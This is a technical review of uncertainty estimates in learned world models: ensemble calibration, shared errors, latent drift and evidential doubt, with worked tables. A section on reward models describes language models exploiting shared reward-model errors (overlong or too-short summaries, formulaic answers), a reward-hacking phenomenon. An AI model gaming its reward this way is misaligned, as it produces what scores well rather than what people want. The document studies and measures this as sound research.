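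Singh examined the released network and also rebuilt the model. Before training, the rebuilt model's outputs, losses and gradients exactly matched those of the released code, so a coding difference is unlikely to explain later discrepancies. The released data contain ten 20-second episodes at 50 steps per second, which give 20 non-overlapping trajectories of 400 steps. The model takes the first 32 steps of a trajectory as input and predicts the other 368.

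The tests supported the original paper's main claim that training a model on its own multi-step forecasts reduces long-range error more than training it on one-step targets. When each of the ten episodes was held out in turn, multi-step training gave lower error at 368 steps on all ten, and the average error was 5.9 times smaller. On short test windows, one-step training gave lower error at one step. Two other claims, about the best history length and rival architectures, were tested only weakly, on four trajectories.

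Singh also found a timing mistake in the released evaluation code, which gave the network each action one step late. This raised the network's one-step error by 55%. The results below use the corrected timing.

#### Overconfidence by horizon

The error-to-spread ratio is the mean absolute error divided by the mean estimate. For a calibrated normal distribution it is 0.80, not 1, because normally distributed errors have an average size of 0.80 standard deviations. The table shows the released network's results. Each row averages over all forecast steps up to the given horizon. The last three columns show coverage after the estimate is multiplied by a correction factor fitted on nine episodes and tested on the tenth.

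| Forecast steps | Error-to-spread ratio | Coverage within σ | One constant factor | One factor per horizon | Within 2σ, one factor per horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 16.2% | 68.6% | 68.6% | 86.3% |
| 8 | 15.1 | 10.0% | 50.6% | 68.4% | 85.1% |
| 32 | 22.6 | 7.0% | 37.1% | 68.3% | 84.5% |
| 100 | 33.4 | 4.6% | 26.5% | 68.2% | 83.5% |
| 368 | 34.4 | 3.6% | 21.2% | 68.2% | 83.6% |

The overconfidence grows with the horizon because the evaluation code averages the five heads' predictions at each step and feeds the average back to every head. Suppose that at each step the heads' predictions of the robot's position differ by 1 centimetre, and their average adds 1 centimetre of error, always in the same direction. After 100 steps the forecast is off by a metre, but the heads still differ by only 1 centimetre because they all started the last step from the same position.

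When each head continues from its own predictions, the differences between heads accumulate. At 100 steps, this raised the released network's coverage from 4.6% to 33%. RWM-U's paper says that uncertainty is "effectively propagated over long horizons", but this is not true of the evaluation code. When RWM-U trains a policy, each simulated environment follows a single head, a procedure Singh did not test.

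Accumulated error cannot explain the ratio of 8.3 at one step, because the network starts that step from a true state. The one-step failure is more serious for a reward penalty, which is meant to reflect one-step error.

The individual heads' predicted noise was even less useful, at about 1/1,800 of the actual error at one step. The code trains each head by squared error on a *sample* from its predicted distribution. On average this loss is (μ − y)² + σ², which is smallest when σ is zero. The Gaussian likelihood loss instead divides the squared error by σ², so it heavily penalizes a σ far smaller than the error. On artificial data with known noise, the released head's predicted noise settled at about 1/22 of the true level. When the head was trained with the likelihood loss, its prediction came within about 2% of the true level on average. RWM-U does not use the predicted noise in its penalty,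 so this fault does not affect the policy.

#### Shared and independent members

Singh also measured how much sharing a trunk reduces disagreement among ensemble members. In RWM-U, each member shares 89% of its parameters with the others. Singh compared three such ensembles, trained from different random seeds, with an ensemble of five separately trained networks. All four ensembles used the released method of feeding back the average prediction and were tested on four trajectories from two held-out episodes.

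| Forecast steps | Ratio, shared trunk | Ratio, independent | Coverage, shared trunk | Coverage, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| 8 | 6.3 | 3.4 | 14.1% | 22.6% |
| 32 | 8.0 | 4.4 | 10.8% | 17.9% |
| 100 | 10.5 | 5.2 | 8.2% | 15.3% |
| 368 | 13.0 | 5.1 | 6.3% | 15.0% |

At 100 steps, independent training halved the ratio of error to spread. The spread grew by a factor of 1.65 and the error fell by a factor of 1.23, so most of the improvement came from the larger spread. At 368 steps, the smaller error accounted for more than half of the improvement.

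A repeat on all 20 trajectories, with three independent members, gave a similar gain of 1.8 times at 100 steps. The separate networks also had 3.5 times as many parameters and were trained on the data in different orders, so the shared trunk may not explain the whole difference. Training the independent members with the likelihood loss produced no further improvement detectable in this test.

### From a ratio of 5.2 to 15% coverage

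At 100 steps, the independent ensemble had a ratio of 5.2 and coverage of 15.31%, where 68.27% was due. A short calculation shows how the two are related. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 5.2σ, an error lies within σ when a standard normal variable lies within 1/5.2, or about 0.19, of zero:

coverage = 2Φ(1/5.2) − 1 ≈ 15.2%

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The result is very close to the measured value, but partly by luck, because the reported 5.2 is the ratio of the *mean absolute* error to the spread. For normal errors, a mean absolute error of 5.2σ corresponds to a standard deviation of 5.2/0.80 ≈ 6.5σ and a coverage of 12.2%.

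The measured coverage is higher because the errors do not follow one normal distribution with a fixed ratio to σ. A few very large errors can raise the mean while many small ones remain inside the interval. For the released network at 100 steps, the same calculation gives 1.9% coverage, compared with the measured 4.6%.

A target of 68.27% is also slightly too high for five members, because their standard deviation is an estimate. If the true value were a sixth draw from the same normal distribution as the members' predictions, it would fall within one sample standard deviation of their average about 59% of the time. This difference explains only a small part of the gap. When each independent member followed its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps reached 60% on the four trajectories, but with three members on all 20 trajectories it reached only 48%.

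### How good the ranking was

The released network's disagreement ranked errors well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 over all steps up to 100. Some of this correlation could arise because error and disagreement may both rise as a forecast gets longer, so Singh compared disagreement with signals that need no ensemble. Disagreement ranked errors better than the number of steps forecast so far at every horizon from 8 steps on. At 100 steps, it also correlated with error more strongly than the size of the model's predicted movement did, with a Pearson correlation of 0.68 against 0.40 on 70 shorter test segments.

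Disagreement was better at identifying which rollouts had large errors than at locating those errors within a rollout. When both quantities were averaged over each of the 20 trajectories, the ordinary correlation between disagreement and error was 0.88. After removing differences between trajectories and the general trend over time, the correlation fell to 0.42, and at 8 and 32 steps it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A designer who wants to cut a rollout at the right step should therefore measure the correlation within rollouts, because pooling all the steps can make the estimate look more useful for that purpose than it is.

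### Where the correction fails

Multiplying σ by a separate correction factor for each horizon brought the share of the released network's errors within σ almost exactly to target. The share within 2σ stayed near 84% instead of 95%, because large errors were more common than in a normal distribution. Multiplying σ widens the interval but does not change the shape of the error distribution.

Nobody outside the original project knows which of the ten episodes the released network was trained on, so its correction may have worked only because it was tested on training data. Singh therefore applied the same procedure to rebuilt ensembles, using episodes left out of their training data. A result passed if coverage was within ten percentage points of the target. Only 72 of 180 combinations of ensemble, test data and horizon passed. The pooled coverage of 67% at 100 steps doesn't show these failures,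 because too much coverage in some episodes offset too little in others.

The factors also did not carry over between models. Factors fitted on a rebuilt ensemble usually gave the wrong coverage for the released network, and vice versa, so a designer who retrains the model has to fit them again.

All these episodes were recorded with one robot using one gait on flat ground, and one policy chose every action. The held-out episodes differ from the training episodes mainly in commanded speed. The estimate was already too small under this mild shift, and the study does not show how much worse it would be for unfamiliar actions.

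### What a correct ranking is still good for

In both sets of tests, the better ensemble measures ranked prediction errors fairly well, with rank correlations of about 0.6 to 0.9. Several uses need only the ranking:

- choosing which situations to record next
- discarding the most uncertain tenth of a batch of simulated transitions
- picking the less uncertain of two plans with similar predicted reward
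- raising an alarm at a threshold chosen from measured errors

A reward penalty is a partial exception, because a larger penalty weight λ makes up for an estimate that is too small by the same factor everywhere. For the released network, however, the factor needed to restore coverage grew from 6.6 at one step to 42 at 368 steps, so one weight cannot match both if the penalty is supposed to cover accumulated error. Singh did not train a policy, so we don't know how much this mismatch would affect a policy's return.

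Estimates that give nearly the same ranking can still perform differently when used as a penalty. Lu and colleagues tried both the ensemble's variance and its standard deviation. Their rank correlations with error were almost identical, but in the search for good settings, the variance never performed well on Hopper, while it brought significant gains on HalfCheetah.

Any method that uses the estimate as an amount of error fails. Suppose a robot plans to stop half a metre from a ledge, and the ensemble gives its position after 100 steps a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, so the ledge appears to be five standard deviations away. If the estimate were too small by a factor of 31, as the released network's was at that horizon, the real standard deviation would be about 3 metres. Jin and colleagues' quantifier and error bounds on a sublevel set fail for the same reason.

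A single fitted constant, like the one in Upadhyay's UNIQ, may be enough to compare tasks at one horizon. But in the robot data, a constant fitted at one step gave 21% coverage over 368 steps.

### Testing without a simulator

Replay needs a simulator that can start from any state, which a hospital or factory may not have. A designer without one can still hold out all the data of one kind. If several operators recorded the pushed block and only one pushed hard, the designer can train the ensemble without that operator's data and then test it on the held-out data. This compares the ensemble's predictions with real outcomes under a substantial shift. If the block breaks free of friction under hard pushes and none of the ensemble's members predicts this, the test will show a large error with little disagreement. Repeating the test with other operators, regions or seasons held out shows how much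 the results vary. None of these tests can show what happens for pushes harder than any in the logs.

Another option is to replace each recorded action with one from a different trajectory, which shows whether the forecast depends on the action. When Singh did this on training episodes, the rebuilt model's error over 8 steps more than tripled, so the model was using the actions. If the uncertainty estimate is meant to detect unfamiliar actions, it should usually rise too. But the logs do not contain the outcomes of the altered actions, so this cannot test whether the estimate matches the error.

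A designer may also build a stand-in for the environment. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) uses a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts what follows a state-action pair from the most similar recorded pairs. The settings that work best in this model are meant to also work best in the real environment, where the agent will continue learning. The paper evaluates the model's rollouts using dynamic time warping, which aligns two sequences by stretching or compressing them in time, then compares them.

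Such a model could help choose a penalty weight for behaviour near the data. It is poorly suited to assessing uncertainty elsewhere because, for an unrecorded action, it returns the outcomes of other actions.

A small number of real trials can fill part of this gap, if the designer can run them safely. Suppose the error stays within its stated bound in all of 60 independent trials, drawn from the situations the policy will meet. The designer can then be 95% confident that the bound fails in at most about 5% of such situations, because a higher failure rate would produce 60 successes less than 5% of the time. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% in the same way would take about 3,000 trials. A new policy would need new trials, because it would meet different situations.

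## Why the estimate can be low where the model is wrong

When a test finds a large error alongside a low uncertainty estimate, the designer still has to work out why the estimate was low. All the ensemble members may have made the same mistake. A latent world model may have encoded an unfamiliar situation as if it were familiar. Or policy training may have led the policy to situations where the estimate happens to be too low.

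### Errors that the members share

Members with the same data and architecture tend to extrapolate alike, as when five members extended the same straight line to a harder push. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what this does to an ensemble. They study networks that grade a language model's answers, but the algebra applies to any ensemble. Suppose each of J members has an error with mean 0 and variance σ², and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. Then

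variance of the error in the members' average = σ² · [ 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J ]

expected disagreement = σ² · (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

Disagreement here is the variance of the members' predictions. The table gives both quantities for five members with σ² = 1.

| Correlation between errors | Squared error of the average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

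The individual members are equally accurate in every row, but as their errors become more alike, their average gets less accurate and they disagree less. Adding members does little to help. When the correlation between their errors is 0.5, averaging five members reduces error about as much as averaging 1.7 independent ones, and averaging a hundred is equivalent to about 2.0.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can find the shared error from the members' outputs alone. If the true outcome were half a metre further on and every member's error changed to offset the difference, the outputs would be the same. To find the error, the designer needs an outside measurement of the outcome, which Afrin and Shihab call an *anchor*.

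With an anchor, shared errors are easy to count. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) defines *average wrong agreement* for classifiers as the share of pairwise comparisons in which two members agree and are both wrong. For continuous predictions, the designer has to choose tolerances. Suppose two predictions agree if they are within 0.1 metres of each other, and a prediction is wrong if it misses by more than 0.1 metres. If all five members predict that the block will move 1.00 metres and it moves 1.50, all ten pairs agree and are wrong. A high share on data held out by operator or season is a clear sign of this fault.

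A noisy anchor can produce the same sign falsely, because its noise shifts every member's measured error by the same amount. If the root mean square is 3 centimetres for the true errors and 4 for the position sensor's noise, it will be 5 for the measured errors. Afrin and Shihab's remedy is a second anchor whose noise is independent of the first anchor's. The designer multiplies the error measured with one sensor by the error measured with the other and averages the products. The noise cancels on average, leaving 9 square centimetres, the mean square of the true errors. The noise in two cameras of the same type may not be independent enough for this.

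### Reward models as a second case

Developers of language models met the same problem with *reward models*, networks trained on a fixed set of human choices between pairs of responses. They then train a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, and these can differ from the responses that people compared.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and network size by pretraining with five different random seeds and fine-tuning each pretrained model five times. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when one model picked the best of several responses, models from the same pretraining run also rated its choice highly, while models from other runs rated it much lower. Models that share pretraining therefore share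 some of the errors that affect which response is selected.

Ensembles of five models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both worked better than a single model. This is consistent with the evidence that members with a shared trunk, who have most of their parameters in common, disagree too little.

Reward models from different pretraining runs still shared some errors. Language models trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. The reward models all made similar errors, so subtracting the standard deviation of their scores could not correct them. Eisenstein and colleagues judged the results partly with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, which might share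 these errors, so they also used a separate language model that had not seen the preference data.

The sign in this case was a behavior that increased during training while every ensemble member gave it a high score. A robot's designer can look for the equivalent by watching the simulated rollouts with the highest penalized reward and checking whether they share an implausible movement.

### Latent states that drift back to the familiar

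An encoder can remove what is unfamiliar about a situation before the input reaches any ensemble. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a maze with a new layout. The world model may reconstruct the agent and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from the training data. Every later prediction then starts from the wrong maze. A designer can detect this before any rollout by comparing the reconstruction with the camera image.

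The model can also remove what is unfamiliar about a state during a rollout. Suppose a latent state of 0 stands for ordinary running and 8 for a robot lying on its back. The real robot stays on its back, but the model halves the latent state at each step. If the ensemble's disagreement is a tenth of the distance from 0, it falls from 0.8 to 0.2 over two steps, while the model's error grows from 0 to 6.

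| Step | True state | Predicted state | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.05 |

By step 4, the model predicts ordinary running with little disagreement. Summing the disagreement, as TATU does with its own estimate, gives only limited protection because the total never exceeds 1.6, however long the rollout continues.

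In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found behaviour like this in the *recurrent state-space model*, the world model used by the Dreamer family of agents. They trained agents on four simulated control tasks, with five runs per task, and added an ensemble of five networks that predicted the next latent state. From each run, they took the ten starting states with the lowest ensemble disagreement and the ten with the highest, and used the world model to simulate 50 steps from each. They used a decoder to translate the latent states into body positions, then replayed the same actions in the true simulator to measure the error.

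From the familiar starts, the error in position grew while disagreement stayed low. From the unfamiliar starts, disagreement began high but soon fell to the level seen from familiar starts, even though the error remained. The model also consistently predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator. When it received a new camera image at every step, its reward predictions were accurate, and so were its position estimates from familiar starts. The decoder is therefore unlikely to be the main source of the growing error.

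Part of the fall in disagreement would have happened anyway, since states chosen for unusually high disagreement tend to lead to more ordinary ones. That doesn't explain why error grew undetected from familiar starts. The evidence that rollouts move towards common latent states is weaker. It consists of two-dimensional plots of the best run for each task, and Berger and colleagues describe these results as observations rather than definitive findings. In the same kind of plot, an ordinary ensemble that predicted joint angles and speeds became unstable from an unfamiliar start, and its disagreement was high. All the Dreamer agents collected their own data, so the size of the effect with a fixed dataset is unknown.

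If disagreement falls along a rollout that began somewhere unfamiliar, the lower values may be misleading. One partial remedy is to use the highest disagreement so far instead of the current value. UNISafe does something similar, because its safety value depends on the worst margin along the path. Using the highest value preserves an early warning, but it doesn't help with rollouts that start somewhere familiar and never show high disagreement. To check those, a designer can replay recorded actions in the model, encode the real images from later in the recording, and compare the encodings with the predicted latent states.

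### When the actions are unlike the recorded ones

Ensemble disagreement can rank errors well for one kind of action and fail for another. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested this on a simulated running cheetah with PreJEPA, a world model that predicts the features produced by a fixed image encoder. The ensemble had five predictors trained from different random seeds. The rank correlation between disagreement and the error in the predicted features was 0.678 when a task policy chose the actions and 0.027 (95% interval −0.029 to 0.080) when the actions were random. When Vakalis varied the starting situations and the actions separately, the correlation fell as either moved away from the training data.

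A correlation near zero means that, among forecasts with random actions, disagreement did not distinguish the worse ones from the better ones. Disagreement may still have been high for all of them, so a threshold might have rejected the whole group. But it would hardly help a planner choose between unfamiliar actions.

Vakalis also compared how the same actions, applied from the same starting state, changed the cheetah's speed five steps later in the simulator and in the world model. The score is R², where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than predicting that the action has no effect. A readout scored about 0.39 on the real later images and between −0.005 and 0.064 on the predictions of the five PreJEPA models, because every model shrank the effect towards zero. Models that all predict almost no effect can agree closely and still be wrong. This may contribute to the weak ranking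 under random actions, but the experiments do not establish the cause.

Three versions of another model, LeWorldModel, scored between −6.33 and −3.36. The change they predicted in the features as a whole pointed in nearly the right direction, but the part that determined speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. Disagreement averaged over all latent dimensions could miss such an error. A designer should therefore decode the quantity the task depends on and measure both error and disagreement for it.

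The distortion varied a lot. On a second task, in which a robotic finger spins an object, only one of three LeWorldModel runs scored below zero. The study covers two tasks, with one measured quantity each and a five-step horizon, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

### How optimization finds the blind spots

Even an uncertainty estimate that is right on average becomes too low for the actions an agent chooses. Suppose an agent can take a well-recorded action worth 0.5 or one of many unfamiliar actions, all worth 0. The model predicts a reward of 1 for every unfamiliar action, so a penalty of 1 would correct every prediction. The uncertainty estimate used as the penalty averages 1 but has a standard deviation of 0.25 across actions. The table gives averages for the unfamiliar action that looks best after the penalty.

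| Number of unfamiliar actions | Its estimated uncertainty | Its penalized reward, λ = 1 | Its penalized reward, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.38 | −0.23 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

The unfamiliar actions are equally poor, so the one that looks best is the one whose uncertainty the estimator underestimated most. A penalty weight that works in a small search can therefore fail in a larger one. With a weight of λ = 1, the agent usually makes the wrong choice once there are 100 unfamiliar actions. With λ = 2, it usually chooses correctly with 100 but not with 1,000.

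Afrin and Shihab bound this effect. If the errors in the candidates' scores have mean 0 and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v, then for the best-scoring of K candidates

average overestimate ≤ √(2v · log K)

In the example, v is 0.0625, so the bound is 0.93 for 1,000 actions and 1.31 for a million. The actual overestimate for 1,000 actions is 0.81. The bound also holds for a search that depends on earlier scores, provided the errors still meet the condition given the search's full history. Policy training is likely to violate this, because a policy that has found an overestimated action keeps returning to it. In the edge-of-reach problem, training kept returning to overestimated values in this way.

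*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise concludes that high accuracy on held-out comparisons is not enough for a reward model, which must also be reliable wherever optimization leads. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) used three reward models trained on bootstrap samples. It reports that keeping a language model closer to the data, through more conservative offline training, does not always make it safer when it later learns online.

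To detect the problem, a designer can compare the ratio of error to estimated uncertainty for chosen actions with the same ratio for actions drawn at random from the same candidates. If true outcomes are unavailable, the designer can use a second estimator that was not used in training, though this is a weaker check. In the example, a second estimator with independent mistakes would give the chosen action an uncertainty of about 1 instead of 0.19. If the second estimator shares the first one's mistakes, it will also fail to flag the bad action, as happened with reward models from the same pretraining run. The second estimator also stops being an independent check once the designer uses it to choose between policies.

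### Adding a data-support score

Distance from the recorded data can help detect wrong predictions that the members agree on, so an obvious remedy is to combine it with disagreement. Vakalis tested an equal-weight average of a disagreement percentile and a distance-based support score. Within PreJEPA, the average improved the rank correlation with error by 0.024. She then applied the same rule, without refitting, to two other kinds of world model on the cheetah task.

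| World model | Disagreement | Combined score | Support score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.776 | 0.756 | 0.521 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.417 | 0.388 | 0.140 |

In both cases, the combined score was slightly but reliably worse than disagreement at ranking errors. Vakalis recommends using disagreement by default and retesting any support score for each new kind of model.

Averaging the two scores may be part of the problem. If the members agree on a very hard push, disagreement might be at the 5th percentile and distance at the 99th, giving an average of 52, which looks ordinary. An alarm that goes off when either score is high would catch this push but would also raise more false alarms. These experiments rule out only one rule on one task, so separate thresholds might still work better.

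### Signals from a generative world model

Hansen and Wang avoid training an ensemble by taking three signals from a single world model that generates video:

- The *round-trip residual* decodes a predicted latent state into an image, encodes it again and measures how much it changed.
- *Flow instability* measures how much the prediction moves during the later steps of removing noise.
- *Inter-seed variance* measures how much predictions differ when generation starts from different random noise.

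They divided each signal by the amount of motion in the scene. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and tested it on about 9,000 held-out sequences. They measured the quality of a rollout by how much it improved on repeating the last frame. All three signals had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with this measure.

Much of that success may come from the motion term. In a nearly still scene, repeating the last frame is hard to beat, so low motion alone should predict a poor score. Motion alone had an AUC of 0.927 for detecting rollouts that did no better than repetition, compared with 0.919 to 0.939 for the three signals. The signals had a clearer advantage in detecting when the model ignored its actions, with AUCs of 0.868 to 0.887, compared with 0.803 for motion.

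The round-trip residual can also be low when the model is wrong. If the encoder has already replaced a new maze with a familiar one, decoding and re-encoding can leave the familiar maze unchanged. On average across ten new tasks, the replacement was evidently not that complete, since the residual was 3.86 before the model trained on them and about 1 afterwards. Inter-seed variance includes randomness in the environment, and it can miss an error that the model makes consistently because there is no second network to compare against.

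Hansen and Wang argue that these failures come mainly from missing data, and their most useful remedies change the data. Sampling every task equally often, rather than every frame, improved rollouts by 0.88 decibels and works with a fixed dataset. They also used the round-trip residual to decide what to record next. With 50 new trajectories per task, performance on ten new tasks rose from 0.276 to 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same number of trajectories from a random policy gave 0.228, and trajectories from experts or human players gave 0.362. Each score averages three episodes per task. Recording new trajectories requires access to the environment, so an offline designer can only ask whoever collects the data to record them. All these results come from Hansen and Wang's own tests of their method in simulation.

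### Learning doubt and carrying it forward

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, estimate how much evidence supports each predicted transition. Their method, LucidWM, works with world models whose latent state consists of several variables, each of which takes one of a fixed number of classes. The network's outputs become non-negative amounts of evidence for the classes. If S is their total and W is a constant, set to 2 in their worked example, then

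doubt = W / (W + S)

The estimated epistemic uncertainty is 1 with no evidence, 0.5 with total evidence of 2, and 0.01 with total evidence of 198. Training pushes the evidence towards zero everywhere, while the prediction loss keeps it higher for recorded transitions. The uncertainty should therefore stay high for state-action pairs that the agent has never tried, even if the predicted outcome looks certain.

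LucidWM then multiplies the trust in successive steps, where trust is approximately 1 minus doubt. This addresses the drift that Berger and colleagues found, because returning to a familiar latent state cannot restore trust lost in earlier steps. If the disagreements in the robot example were doubts, the last step would have a doubt of only 0.05, but the accumulated trust would be 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.08.

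Wen and colleagues tested the method with four world models. In one test, they opened a door in a maze to a room that had been sealed during training. Doubt separated views of the new room from familiar views with AUCs of 0.77 to 0.96. The deep ensemble, tested on only one of the four models, had an AUC of 0.21, so it tended to rate the new room as more familiar than the rest of the maze. When random actions replaced the true ones in simulated rollouts, doubt rose by at least 15% for every model and task. In the case with the smallest rise, a Laplace approximation did almost as well, with a rise of 14%.

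In another test, discarding the fifth of simulated steps with the lowest accumulated trust removed 32% of the prediction error, compared with 19% when steps were chosen by their individual uncertainty alone. Discarding the latest steps worked about as well as using accumulated trust, because errors grow over the rollout. Among steps at the same depth, discarding the least trusted still removed up to 23% of the error, so trust provides some information about error beyond how far into the rollout a step is.

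The demonstrations of better decisions are much smaller. LucidWM raised an alarm before each of 20 falls by a simulated robot. In one maze run, an agent that turned back when doubt stayed high reached its goal in 190 steps, compared with 362 without this rule. These results also come only from the method's authors, and they do not show how doubt behaves when a policy trains on a fixed dataset with large gaps. A neural network computes the doubt, so the evidence is not guaranteed to fall to zero for every unfamiliar pair. Doubt also cannot reveal a new situation if the encoder represents it as a familiar one.

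The planning rule multiplies each predicted reward by the accumulated trust, so rewards at untrusted steps shrink towards zero. Like ending rollouts with a value of zero, as Fang and colleagues do, this is pessimistic only if rewards cannot be negative. Even when rewards are positive, a planner that compares many plans will tend to choose those whose uncertainty is underestimated.
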